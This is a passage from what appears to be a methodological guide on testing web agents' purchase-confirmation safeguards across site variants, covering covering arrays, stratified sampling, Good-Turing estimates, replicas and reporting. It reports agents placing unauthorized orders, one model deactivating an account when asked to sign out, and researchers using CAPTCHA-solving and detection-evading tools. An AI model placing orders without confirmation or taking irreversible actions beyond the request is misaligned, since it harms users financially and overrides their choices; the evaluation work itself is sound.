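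The two kinds of factor therefore need different sampling methods. An evaluator can plan the values of settable factors in advance so that a few tests cover many combinations. The evaluator can only sample assigned factors at random, using a fresh visitor profile for each draw. If the evaluator doesn't know whether the experiment assigns variants by cookie or by account, each profile needs a new cookie and a new account. If the site's operator agrees to turn on a feature flag for a test account, a hidden experiment becomes a settable factor.

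### Covering every pair of settings

Suppose the grocery site operates in three countries. The evaluator can also vary seven factors with two options each: login state, device, browser, internet connection, the state of the cart, delivery or pickup, and payment method. Together they allow 3 × 2⁷ = 384 combinations.

Combinatorial testing covers every small combination of settings instead of every complete combination. The most common version covers every pair, such as "Germany and card" or "phone and pickup". The eight factors have 126 such pairs, and each session covers 28 of them because it includes a setting for every factor. A list of tests that includes every pair at least once is called a covering array.

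The array needs at least six tests, because each of the three countries has to appear with both login states. Colbourn gives the general form of this limit: multiply the numbers of settings of the two factors that have the most. Here six tests are too few. Each country would get two tests, and the second would have to reverse every two-way setting of the first, which leaves room for only four two-way factors. Seven tests have room for six, and eight are enough for all seven:

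| Test | Country | Login | Device | Browser | Connection | Cart | Order | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | US | Logged in | Phone | Firefox | Home | Leftover item | Pickup | PayPal |
| 2 | US | Logged in | Desktop | Chrome | Data center | Leftover item | Delivery | Card |
| 3 | US | Guest | Phone | Chrome | Data center | Empty | Pickup | Card |
| 4 | US | Guest | Desktop | Firefox | Home | Empty | Delivery | PayPal |
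| 5 | Germany | Guest | Desktop | Chrome | Home | Empty | Delivery | Card |
| 6 | Germany | Logged in | Phone | Firefox | Data center | Leftover item | Pickup | PayPal |
| 7 | UK | Guest | Desktop | Chrome | Home | Leftover item | Pickup | PayPal |
| 8 | UK | Logged in | Phone | Firefox | Data center | Empty | Delivery | Card |

A reader can check any two columns by hand. For example, guests pay by card in tests 3 and 5 and by PayPal in tests 4 and 7, while logged-in customers pay by card in tests 2 and 8 and by PayPal in tests 1 and 6. There is a quicker check when every factor has only two settings. In *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) prove that such an array covers every pair if every column has each setting in exactly half of the tests and no two columns are identical or exact opposites. They also show that the number of tests grows slowly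 as factors are added. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 combinations, but six tests cover all their pairs.

Testing pairs of settings matters because one setting can hide a fault that another causes. In the earlier German example, paying by PayPal hid the failure of a rule that looked for English button text. An evaluator who starts from an American PayPal order and changes one setting at a time would test Germany only with PayPal and miss the fault. Test 5 avoids this by combining Germany with card payment.

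Impossible combinations complicate the design. Suppose the evaluator changes the last column to say "saved card" where it now says PayPal, and "no saved card" elsewhere. A guest can't have a saved card, so tests 4 and 7 become impossible. Deleting them would leave only one British test, on a phone, so no test would cover British customers on desktop computers. Serra and colleagues note that forbidding even some pairs makes the smallest array much harder to find. Evaluators can leave the search to software, and *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs for it, including ACTS and PICT.

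A covering array also relies on a faulty combination always causing a failure, which is rarely true of an agent. If the agent orders without asking in 40% of sessions with a given pair, running a test with that pair six times gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Running every test in the array above six times takes 48 sessions instead of eight.

### How many conditions a failure needs

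Testing pairs of conditions is a good strategy only if few failures need three or more conditions at once. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compares 329 error reports from a large NASA system for managing scientific data with earlier studies of other systems. In every system, a single condition or a pair caused most failures, and no failure needed more than six conditions. Testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws in 109 medical device recalls that had enough detail to analyze. In NASA's planning software for a spacecraft, testing pairs revealed over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interface.

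These studies count only faults that somebody reported, so they could miss some. A fault that needs seven conditions might occur so rarely that nobody reports it.

Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *Test them all, is it worth it?* by testing every configuration of JHipster, a program that generates web applications. The tests took four nights on 80 machines. Of the 26,256 configurations, 36% failed, and six faults caused nearly all the failures. Five of the faults each occurred only when two particular options were combined, and the sixth only when four were.

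Because Halin and colleagues knew every fault, they could compare ways of choosing a smaller sample. A set of 41 configurations that covered every pair of options found five of the six faults, while 41 random configurations found 4.5 on average. A set of 126 that covered every combination of three options found all six, though it caught the fault involving four options only by luck. The 12 configurations that JHipster's own developers regularly tested found none. Covering pairs was therefore modestly better than choosing at random, and both were far better than a short list chosen by hand.

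NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance and warns that covering only pairs is not enough. For the grocery site, covering all combinations of four factors would take at least 24 tests, and covering those of six would take at least 96.

### Whether the pattern holds for agents

Agents differ from the software in these studies because their behavior depends on the order of events. Kuhn and colleagues warn that combinatorial testing may work less well for software that must be tested with sequences of events. An agent's session is such a sequence, and an early page can determine whether the agent reaches a later one.

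In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), the study that introduced TrickyArena, researchers watched 50 recordings in which weaker agents had avoided a deceptive design but failed the task. In most, the agent had become stuck at an obstacle or had failed before it reached the deceptive step. Likewise, if the agent in test 6 stalls on a phone menu, the session doesn't show how it pays by PayPal in Germany. An evaluator should count a pair as covered only if the agent reached the page where the pair matters.

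Language models can also respond to a combination in ways that single changes don't predict. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, gave five OpenAI models 164 programming problems under 27 combinations of three factors: the required output format, an assigned role and urgent wording. They calculated

interaction = actual score − (baseline score + sum of the three separate effects)

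For GPT-4o-mini, one combination scored 12.2 percentage points below this prediction. The newer GPT-4.1 models showed no such pattern. The formula subtracts only the effects of single factors, so some or all of the 12.2 points may come from interactions between pairs of factors. If so, a pairwise test could have revealed the problem. The study tested older models on programming, so it shows only that such interactions are possible and that they differ between models.

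Evidence from simpler systems is more encouraging. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tested five models that classify images or text, disturbing the inputs in several ways, such as adding blur or brightness. From tests with one or two disturbances, they predicted the models' accuracy under three or four with an overall error below 7%. That is accurate enough to rank conditions by difficulty, but much too coarse for testing a safeguard that should fail in less than 1% of sessions. They also warn that the predictions can be wrong when three disturbances interact in a way that tests of pairs don't reveal, and suggest using a small part of the testing budget for tests that combine three disturbances.

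No study has yet measured how many page conditions must combine to make an agent's safeguard fail. Until one does, covering every pair of conditions is a reasonable minimum. The evaluator can also test every combination of the few factors that affect the order step. For country, login state and payment method, that adds up to 12 combinations.

### Interactions between a site's own experiments

Companies also want to know whether their experiments interfere with each other. In an example from lukasvermeer.nl's *interaction effects in online experimentation* (2023), one experiment raises sales by 5% and another by 10%. Visitors in both should buy about 15.5% more (1.05 × 1.10), so if they buy 50% less, the experiments interact.

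Such interactions seem to be very rare. Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* describes a search for them in four products, each with hundreds of experiments a day and millions of users. The company compared every pair of experiments that ran on the same day. It detected no interactions in three products. In the fourth, about one in 50,000 combinations of a pair and a measure showed an interaction, and none of these reversed an experiment's result. Microsoft's example of a conflict is one experiment that turns an advertisement's text red while another turns its background red.

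This result is less reassuring for agents, because it is based on measures of how people behave. If one experiment renamed the order button and another hid the total, as in an earlier example, the company would probably see no interaction between them, even though an agent could lose two safeguards at once. Microsoft also says it could have missed small interactions, and a failure that affects only agents would have little effect on the overall figures unless agents made up much of the traffic.

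### Oversampling rare but costly variants

Once an evaluator knows which variants exist, they decide how many runs to give each one. Allocating runs in proportion to real use puts most of them on the most common page. Stratified sampling divides sessions into groups, called strata, and lets the evaluator choose the number of runs in each. The evaluator then weights each group's failure rate by its exposure share.

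Suppose the grocery site also sells party platters, which it doesn't refund. Platters account for 2% of the agent's sessions. A mistaken platter order costs the user $600, and a mistaken grocery order costs $10. If the evaluator divided 1,000 runs in proportion to use, only 20 would involve platters. The evaluator instead makes 600 grocery runs, 6 of which fail, and 400 platter runs, 40 of which fail.

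| | Exposure share | Failure rate | Share × rate | Average loss per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 98% | 1% | 0.98% | $0.10 |
| Platters | 2% | 10% | 0.20% | $1.20 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.18% | $1.30 |

Without the weights, the estimate would be 4.6% instead of 1.18%. The table shows that platters account for about 17% of the failures but 92% of the loss. The standard error of the average loss is about $0.18 with 400 platter runs, but with only 20 it would be about $0.80, which is too large to be useful.

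To oversample a variant that the site assigns, the evaluator can create many accounts and return to the ones that received it, preferably several.

### Where exposure shares come from

The developer's record of real sessions is the best source for how common each variant is, because it covers the people who use the agent. If the software records a short description of each checkout, such as its button labels and the order of its steps, the developer can count how often each variant appears. An outside evaluator can estimate each variant's share by opening the site with many fresh profiles, as Hannak and colleagues did for Expedia's three buckets. A site's operator knows exactly what share of all visitors gets each variant in its experiments, but those visitors may differ from the agent's users in country, account history and device.

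Wrong shares bias the average, and more runs don't correct the error. With two groups, the bias is

bias = (error in the share) × (difference between the two failure rates)

If platters really make up 5% of sessions instead of 2%, the estimated failure rate is too low by 0.27 percentage points (0.03 × 9). The estimated average loss is off by much more, at $1.30 instead of $3.10, because a platter session costs so much more than a grocery session. If both groups had the same failure rate and cost, a wrong share wouldn't affect either estimate. An evaluator who is unsure of a share should calculate the result for the lowest and highest plausible values and report both.

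### Estimating what remains unseen

Weighting works only for variants the evaluator has found. The Good-Turing rule, named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, estimates how much of the traffic goes to the rest:

chance that the next session shows a new variant ≈ (variants seen exactly once) / (number of sessions)

If 8 variants appeared exactly once in 200 independent sessions, about 4% of future sessions will show a variant that the evaluator hasn't seen. A session picked at random from the 200 has an 8 in 200 chance of showing a variant that none of the other 199 showed, because only those 8 variants appeared once. The chance is almost the same for a new session, which is compared with 200 earlier sessions instead of 199.

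The estimate is rough. If another four variants appeared exactly twice, its standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the true figure could be as high as 8%. Even when the estimate is zero, some variants may remain unseen, since 200 sessions have an 82% chance of missing a variant that appears in 0.1% of sessions.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought the idea into software testing from ecology, where researchers use the rare species in a sample to estimate how many species they have missed. In software, an input corresponds to an animal, and a program behavior, such as the path the program follows through its code, corresponds to a species. Böhme tested the estimates by running AFL, a tool that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs, on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates were fairly accurate and improved as AFL generated more inputs, even though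 AFL chooses new inputs based partly on the results of earlier ones.

According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), if testing has revealed no error, the Good-Turing estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one, because a first error would be a new discovery. An agent can fail on a page it handled correctly before, so the bound holds for agents only if the evaluator counts "ordered without asking on page A" and "asked on page A" as separate discoveries. Even then, 200 independent runs without an error give a tighter limit of 1.5% by the rule of three. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful when the 200 sessions only recorded pages and the evaluator tested the safeguard separately, on variants chosen from that record. In that case, 4% is the estimated share of real use that those tests don't represent.

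The result depends heavily on how the evaluator groups pages into variants. If each change of advertisement counts as a new variant, nearly all 200 sessions look unique and the estimate is close to 100%. If the evaluator compares only the general layout, they will miss a renamed order button. It makes sense to group pages by the features that safeguards rely on: the labels of consequential buttons, the order of the steps, the charges in the displayed total, any preselected items, and the click that places the order. Comparing two visits by the same profile shows which of the remaining differences are page churn.

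The sessions also have to resemble real use. Two hundred new American accounts give no estimate for returning customers in Germany. For the same reason, an evaluator can't apply the rule to sessions from a covering array, which deliberately includes rare settings more often than they occur in real use. The estimate also goes out of date when the site starts new experiments or changes their traffic shares.

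### A sampling plan for the grocery agent

Suppose the developer's records show that 70% of the grocery agent's sessions are in the United States, 20% in the United Kingdom and 10% in Germany. The evaluator has about $2,000. As in the earlier example, each account costs $5 to set up and each run costs 50 cents.

The first stage finds the variants. The evaluator creates 200 independent profiles that match real use: 140 American, 40 British and 20 German, with the usual mix of devices and account histories. The test agent declares the same identity and runs on the same kind of connection as the released agent. It goes through the checkout once with each profile, and the evaluator groups the recorded pages by the features that safeguards rely on. Four variants appear repeatedly and eight appear once, so about 4% of real sessions probably involve a variant that this stage didn't find. The stage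 costs $1,100.

The second stage looks for dangerous combinations of settings. The evaluator runs each of the eight tests in the covering array six times with new profiles, for $264. The agent orders without asking in several runs of tests 1, 3 and 6, but never in the other five tests. These three tests share only the settings "phone" and "pickup", and no other test has both. The evaluator looks at the pages and finds that pickup orders on phones skip the review page. This variant is one of the eight that appeared only once in the first stage. The evaluator leaves these 48 runs out of the average because phone pickups are much rarer in real use than in the array.

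In the third stage, the evaluator measures failure rates by returning to the accounts that received each variant and testing the safeguards there. Rare variants get more runs than a proportional split would give them. These 980 runs cost $490, which brings the total to $1,854.

| Variant | Sessions in the first stage | Estimated share | Failures in the third stage | Share × failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
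| Separate review page | 120 | 60% | 1 of 200 | 0.30% |
| Everything on one page | 50 | 25% | 2 of 100 | 0.50% |
| German order button | 18 | 9% | 5 of 100 | 0.45% |
| Choosing a delivery time places the order | 4 | 2% | 60 of 100 | 1.20% |
| Eight variants seen once | 8 | 4% | 30 of 480 | 0.25% |
| Total | 200 | 100% | 98 of 980 | 2.70% |

The weighted failure rate is 2.7%, although the agent failed in 10% of the test runs. The weighted rate covers only the variants that the evaluator found, which account for about 96% of sessions. The overall rate could range from about 2.6%, if the agent never fails in the other 4% of sessions, to about 6.6%, if it always does. All 30 failures in the "seen once" row came from the phone pickup page, where the agent failed in half of its 60 runs.

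The developer should start with the page on which choosing a delivery time places the order, since it causes 44% of the expected failures. Its estimate is also the least certain, because the page appeared in only four of 200 sessions. That is consistent with a true share of about 0.5% to 5%, so this page alone could add 0.3% to 3% to the average. Another hundred runs on it would hardly narrow that range. The evaluator would learn more by asking the developer to count how often the page appears in real sessions, or by opening the site with several hundred more profiles.

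## Where to run the tests: live sites, recordings, replicas and real sessions

In the sampling plan for the grocery agent, the estimated cost of a run was 50 cents, but 98 of the 980 runs in the third stage ended in an unauthorized order. On a live site, these would be real orders of about $110 each. Unless somebody canceled them in time, they would cost $10,780, more than five times the budget. Testing on a copy of the site avoids this cost, but the agent then encounters only the variants that somebody copied.

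### One version or many

Benchmark designers usually try to give every agent the same pages. Akkil and colleagues audited the WebVoyager benchmark and compared 11 published results on it. Two came from agents running in India, one came from an agent in the United States, and the locations of the other eight were unknown. Location can change how hard a task is as well as how a page looks. For example, ESPN may leave the National Hockey League off its home page for visitors in some places, so an agent there has to look harder for a hockey score.

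The audit's proposal to run every agent from one country has a good statistical basis. Suppose an evaluator tests two identical agents on the grocery site, each with ten random accounts, and a tenth of all accounts get the dangerous checkout. There is a 45% chance that one agent gets that checkout at least once and the other never does (2 × 0.9¹⁰ × (1 − 0.9¹⁰)). The evaluator could easily conclude, wrongly, that one agent is safer. Giving both agents the same page prevents this error.

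However, testing on a fixed page can rank agents wrongly, and repeating the test won't reveal the error. Suppose agent X fails in 1% of sessions on the American page and 12% on the German one, while agent Y fails in 2% and 3%. A test run only from the United States will favor X. If a fifth of the users are in Germany and the rest are in the United States, X fails in 3.2% of all sessions and Y in only 2.2%.

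An evaluator can make a comparison both fair and realistic by sampling many variants and testing both agents on each one. This takes more runs, and it is awkward on live sites, because the first agent's session can change the account the second agent needs. The evaluator then has to find two accounts with the same variant and similar histories.

The audit also shows how hard it is to explain a difference between two published scores. Akkil and colleagues measured a 68.6% success rate for OpenAI's Operator on their revised benchmark, while OpenAI had reported 87% on the original. The revised benchmark replaced easy tasks with harder ones and counted a task as failed if the agent finished it on a different website. Two people reviewed each run on the revised benchmark, but OpenAI's grading method is unknown. OpenAI had also left out an unknown number of the original tasks. Location may explain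 some of the gap or none of it, because Akkil and colleagues recommend an American network address but don't report where they ran Operator.

One revision especially affects safeguard testing. The original benchmark told agents to "book" a hotel near the Louvre, although graders often only wanted them to find a suitable one. The new version says "find". This makes grading more consistent, but it also removes the irreversible step, so an agent could complete every such task without reaching a payment button.

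### What replicas make possible

*REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, argues for testing on replicas. Live sites change constantly, evaluators can't make them run out of stock or return an error on demand, and an agent may spend real money. The researchers therefore built imitations of 11 popular services, including Amazon, Airbnb, Uber and Gmail. They kept prices, stock levels and dates constant, logged the visitor in beforehand, and left out CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep out automated visitors.

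Each replica stores its data in the browser, so the scoring software can compare it before and after a run and list everything the agent changed. Garg and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to buy two items from the imitation Amazon. It added only one to the cart, didn't notice, and went through the checkout. On a live site, an evaluator who stopped every run before payment would not have seen whether the agent completed this purchase.

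An evaluator can also change how REAL's sites behave by adding options to a web address. On the imitation Uber, these options can make a booking fail, slow down the search for a driver, change the price calculation or load data for New York. Another option, available on every site, hides the labels that describe page elements to screen readers and some agents. Garg and colleagues describe no option that changes the order of the checkout steps, so an evaluator who wanted to test a one-page checkout would have to build one.

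Ishmam and Marino (2026) object to live benchmarks because the web changes in ways nobody can predict or control. They also criticize replicas that exist in only one version, since agents that do well on them often do worse elsewhere. Their benchmark, *TIMEWARP*, consists of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs modeled on different eras of the web. Agents attempt the same 231 goals on every design, for a total of 1,386 tasks. The data also stay the same, so a difference in results comes from the design or from chance.

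These designs imitate change over time, but the same method would work for variants that a site serves at the same time, much as OpenApps and WebPageBench vary themes and single controls. Adding a design takes fairly little work, mostly writing new pages, because the designs all share one underlying program. Ishmam and Marino also found that agents that read a page's text became brittle after training on a single version. A developer who trains and tests an agent on the same replica may therefore get a result that is too good.

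Replicas leave two large gaps. They can measure a variant's failure rate but not its exposure share, because no real site is assigning variants to visitors. They also contain only variants that somebody already knew about, so a replica won't skip the review page for pickup orders on phones if nobody has noticed that the real site does.

### Five ways to obtain variants

Replicas are one of five ways to put different pages in front of an agent. The table compares them.

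| Source of pages | What it can sample | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Live sessions stopped before the final step | Whatever the site serves to the test profiles, including hidden experiments | The final step and anything after it |
| Recorded pages | Any captured variant, as often as needed | Pages the agent would have reached by another route |
| Replicas with switches | Any design the evaluator builds, including the final step | Unknown variants, exposure shares and usually bot detection |
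| Scripts that alter live pages | New wording, layouts and offers on many real sites | Changes to what the site's server does |
| Logs of real sessions | The variants that users' agents receive, in their real proportions | What another agent or safeguard would have done |

Stopping a live session before the final step is hard because variants can differ in which step is final. Software that stops the agent at the "Place order" button works on the old grocery checkout but fails on the new one, where choosing a delivery time places the order. Using browser automation tools to block the request that submits the order would be safer, but that request may also differ between variants. The evaluator should therefore have a second protection, such as a payment card with a very low limit or an order that is free to cancel.

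Recorded pages work well for testing a checking model that judges one click at a time, since it needs only the page and the proposed action. They work less well for whole sessions. If the person who made the recording chose a delivery time before opening the cart, and the agent does the reverse, the next page may be missing from the recording. The recording also doesn't show whether "Buy now" charges a saved card unless the person who made it clicked the button.

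Logs from consenting users are the best source for rare variants. If a product had 100,000 sessions a day on one site, a variant shown in 0.1% of them would appear about 100 times a day. Developers can also run a new checking model on the logged pages without letting it act, and see which past clicks it would have stopped, but not what the agent would have done next. The failures in a log have already harmed somebody, so logs can't replace testing before release.

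### Altering live pages in the tester's browser

A script in the tester's browser can create variants of a live site without a replica. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to add dark patterns to 55 live sites, including Amazon, Target and Domino's. Each of its 123 alterations detects a particular page, such as a product page, and changes it, for example by adding a preselected membership for $99.99 a year. It then records whether the visitor declined. A language model drafted the code and a researcher corrected it, which could take about 30 minutes per alteration.

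Five agents attempted 313 tasks on these pages, and 29 people each did 10 to 20 of them. People avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. Avoidance depended far more on the type of pattern than on who faced it. People and agents together avoided 99% of designs that made the unwanted option more prominent, but only 29% of preselected options and 11% of designs that hid important information, such as a fee. The alterations were also realistic, as 25 of the 29 people believed the sites themselves had made them.

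The software around the model may have affected the results. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided 93% of pop-up ads but only 47% of disguised ads in Browser Use, which reads the page's code and a screenshot. With Anthropic's own tool, which uses only screenshots, it avoided 66% of pop-up ads and 84% of disguised ones. Each figure comes from about 30 tasks, and the differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, the recordings suggest that the boxes Browser Use draws around buttons contributed to the differences. A box made a faint "close" button easier to find, but the box around a fake button left the small word "Advertisement" outside it.

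SusBench does not test confirmation requests. OpenAI's agent often paused to ask for permission, and the researchers had another model automatically answer "yes" so the run could continue. If the agent asked whether to add a preselected warranty, the model would say yes, and the study would count the warranty as a failure. An evaluator could adapt the method by giving the answering model the user's real wishes and recording whether each question mentioned every charge.

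A more basic limit is that a browser script can't change what the server does. It can rename "Place order" as "Continue", but it can't make the site charge a card one step earlier. The script also modifies whichever variant the site has served, so two testers who use the same script may still see different pages. Testers should therefore save the original page too.

Depending on the agent, between 6% and 13% of SusBench runs ended without a response to the altered page, sometimes for ordinary reasons such as a coffee shop being closed at night. Guo and colleagues excluded these runs and had already left out sites where a CAPTCHA blocked the agents.

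### Why account state is hard to reset

Clearing cookies resets the browser but not the account's settings, which the site keeps on its own servers. Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues faced this problem in *WebSP-Eval* when they tested eight models on security and privacy tasks, such as turning off email notifications, on 28 live sites. Every run had to start with the same settings, and creating a new account for each run would have taken too long.

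Instead, they recorded the clicks that put each setting in the right position and had software replay them before every run. Chrome's built-in recorder often failed because some sites rebuild their pages in a way that changes how software identifies each button, so the researchers wrote their own tool, which tries several ways of finding a button. Recordings can still stop working when a site changes. During the experiments, the game store Steam renamed a menu entry from "Cookies and Browsing" to "Data and Browsing". Making and testing a new recording takes about two minutes.

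Whether settings started on or off had a large effect on some models. Ramesh and colleagues ran 62 tasks twice, once with the settings on and once with them off. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded both times on 22 tasks, only with the settings on in 19, only with them off in 8, and neither time on 13. Many tasks told the agent to turn something off. When it was already off, the agent only had to leave it alone, but models often clicked anyway and turned it on. The stronger Gemini 3 Pro succeeded both times on 47 tasks. Each figure comes from single runs, so some of the difference is chance, but an evaluator who always starts from the same settings could miss a common error.

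Replaying clicks can't undo every change to an account. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to sign out of Pinterest, it deactivated the account. A successful purchase also permanently turns a new customer's account into a returning customer's. Evaluators therefore need spare accounts for any test that an agent might complete.

Ramesh and colleagues also left out sites that require a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, and sites that verify personal information, such as banks. This made automated testing possible but excluded some of the sites where a mistake would do the most harm. Evaluators will probably need a replica or the site's cooperation to test those.

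### Help from the site's operator

A site's operator could remove most of these obstacles by providing test accounts. The evaluator could then choose which page variant each account sees, pay with a card that never gets charged, and reset the order history afterwards.

The evaluator would then depend on the operator to disclose every variant, and a shop that profits from a preselected add-on has a reason not to disclose the variant that includes it. The evaluator can check by visiting the site with a few dozen ordinary profiles, which will probably reveal any common variant that the operator omits. Test accounts may also skip fraud checks and bot detection, so the evaluator should compare a few sessions on them with sessions on ordinary accounts.

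### What developers disclose about their test pages

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the successor to Operator asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI considers this overall rate an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The rate was higher for critical actions, at 100.0% for both financial transactions and changes to permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

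The results don't list the sites, countries, login states or number of cases. Without the number of cases, a reader can't use the rule of three to estimate how far below an observed 100% the true rate could plausibly be.

Login state matters for this product because it changes which safeguards are active. OpenAI turned on a "watch mode" when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in email or bank account. This mode paused the agent if the user left. A test without a login would not include this protection, and a test in a bank account might show little about how safe the agent is in a grocery shop where watch mode stays off.

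The more recent card for GPT-6 Astra describes tests in "realistic browsing and professional computer environments". OpenAI noted in a later clarification about its alignment evaluations that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution would be useful beside every confirmation rate.

Google's published results for Project Mariner, its experimental web agent, have similar gaps. Akkil and colleagues list success rates of 83.5% and 90.5% on WebVoyager, but it is unknown where the runs took place or how many tasks Google removed. These rates measure completed tasks, not confirmations.

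Developers may have good reason not to publish the exact pages, since other companies could train their agents on them. But they could still report the countries, login states and number of page variants tested in a system card, without naming the sites.

### Site terms, privacy and cost

Many sites' terms restrict automated access or allow each person only one account. An evaluator who needs 200 profiles should check the terms and, where they forbid the test, ask for permission or use a replica. Researchers disagree about how to handle CAPTCHAs. Ramesh and colleagues used CAPTCHA-solving software and a browser tool designed to avoid detection. Akkil and colleagues consider it unrealistic and ethically problematic to expect agents to get past CAPTCHAs on their own, and they let a person step in. Disguising the test agent can also make the results less relevant to the released agent, unless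 it uses the same disguise.

Logs and recordings raise privacy problems, since a logged-in page can contain a customer's name, address, orders and messages. A developer who only wants to count variants can avoid most of these problems by storing just a short description of each checkout and whether the agent asked before ordering. Building a replica requires a full copy of the page, so the developer could ask a small group of users for permission to store copies of their pages, and remove personal details before saving them.

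The cheapest place to test a page variant depends on how often the agent fails on it. Suppose a replica of one checkout costs $800 to build. On the page where choosing a delivery time places the order, the agent failed in 60 of 100 runs. At $110 an order, those failures would cost $6,600 on the live site, so the replica is cheaper. On the checkout with a separate review page, the agent failed once in 200 runs. One order costs less than a replica, and the live page is more realistic.

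An evaluator can therefore use live sessions and logs to find variants, build replicas of the dangerous ones, and keep testing the rest on the live site. The evaluator should also check each replica against the original, because the failure rate on the replica may not apply to the real site if the agent takes different steps on the two before it reaches the order.

### What a report should state

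A failure rate is useful only if readers know which pages and visitors it describes. The table adds invented details to the earlier grocery agent example to show what a report could include.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Country | 140 profiles in the United States, 40 in the United Kingdom and 20 in Germany, each with a local network address and language setting |
| Login state | All logged in with a saved card; 150 accounts with past orders and 50 without |
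| Client | The released browser extension on home connections, with its usual declared identity |
| Dates | November 9–20, 2026 |
| Source of pages | Live site for finding variants; replicas for the two most dangerous checkouts |
| Independent profiles | 200 for finding variants and 48 for testing combinations of settings, each with a new account and new cookies |
| Variants seen | 12, with the button labels, steps and charges of each |
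| Weights | Each variant's share of the first 200 sessions |
| Scope of the claim | A failure rate of 2.7% on variants that cover about 96% of sessions; 2.6% to 6.6% overall, before sampling error |

The report should also list the number of runs and failures for each variant, so readers can recalculate the failure rate for their own users. For example, the agent failed in 5 of 100 runs on the page with the German order button. A developer whose users all receive that page should expect a failure rate of about 5%, not 2.7%. Neither figure would apply to a new checkout experiment if the shop starts one on November 21.
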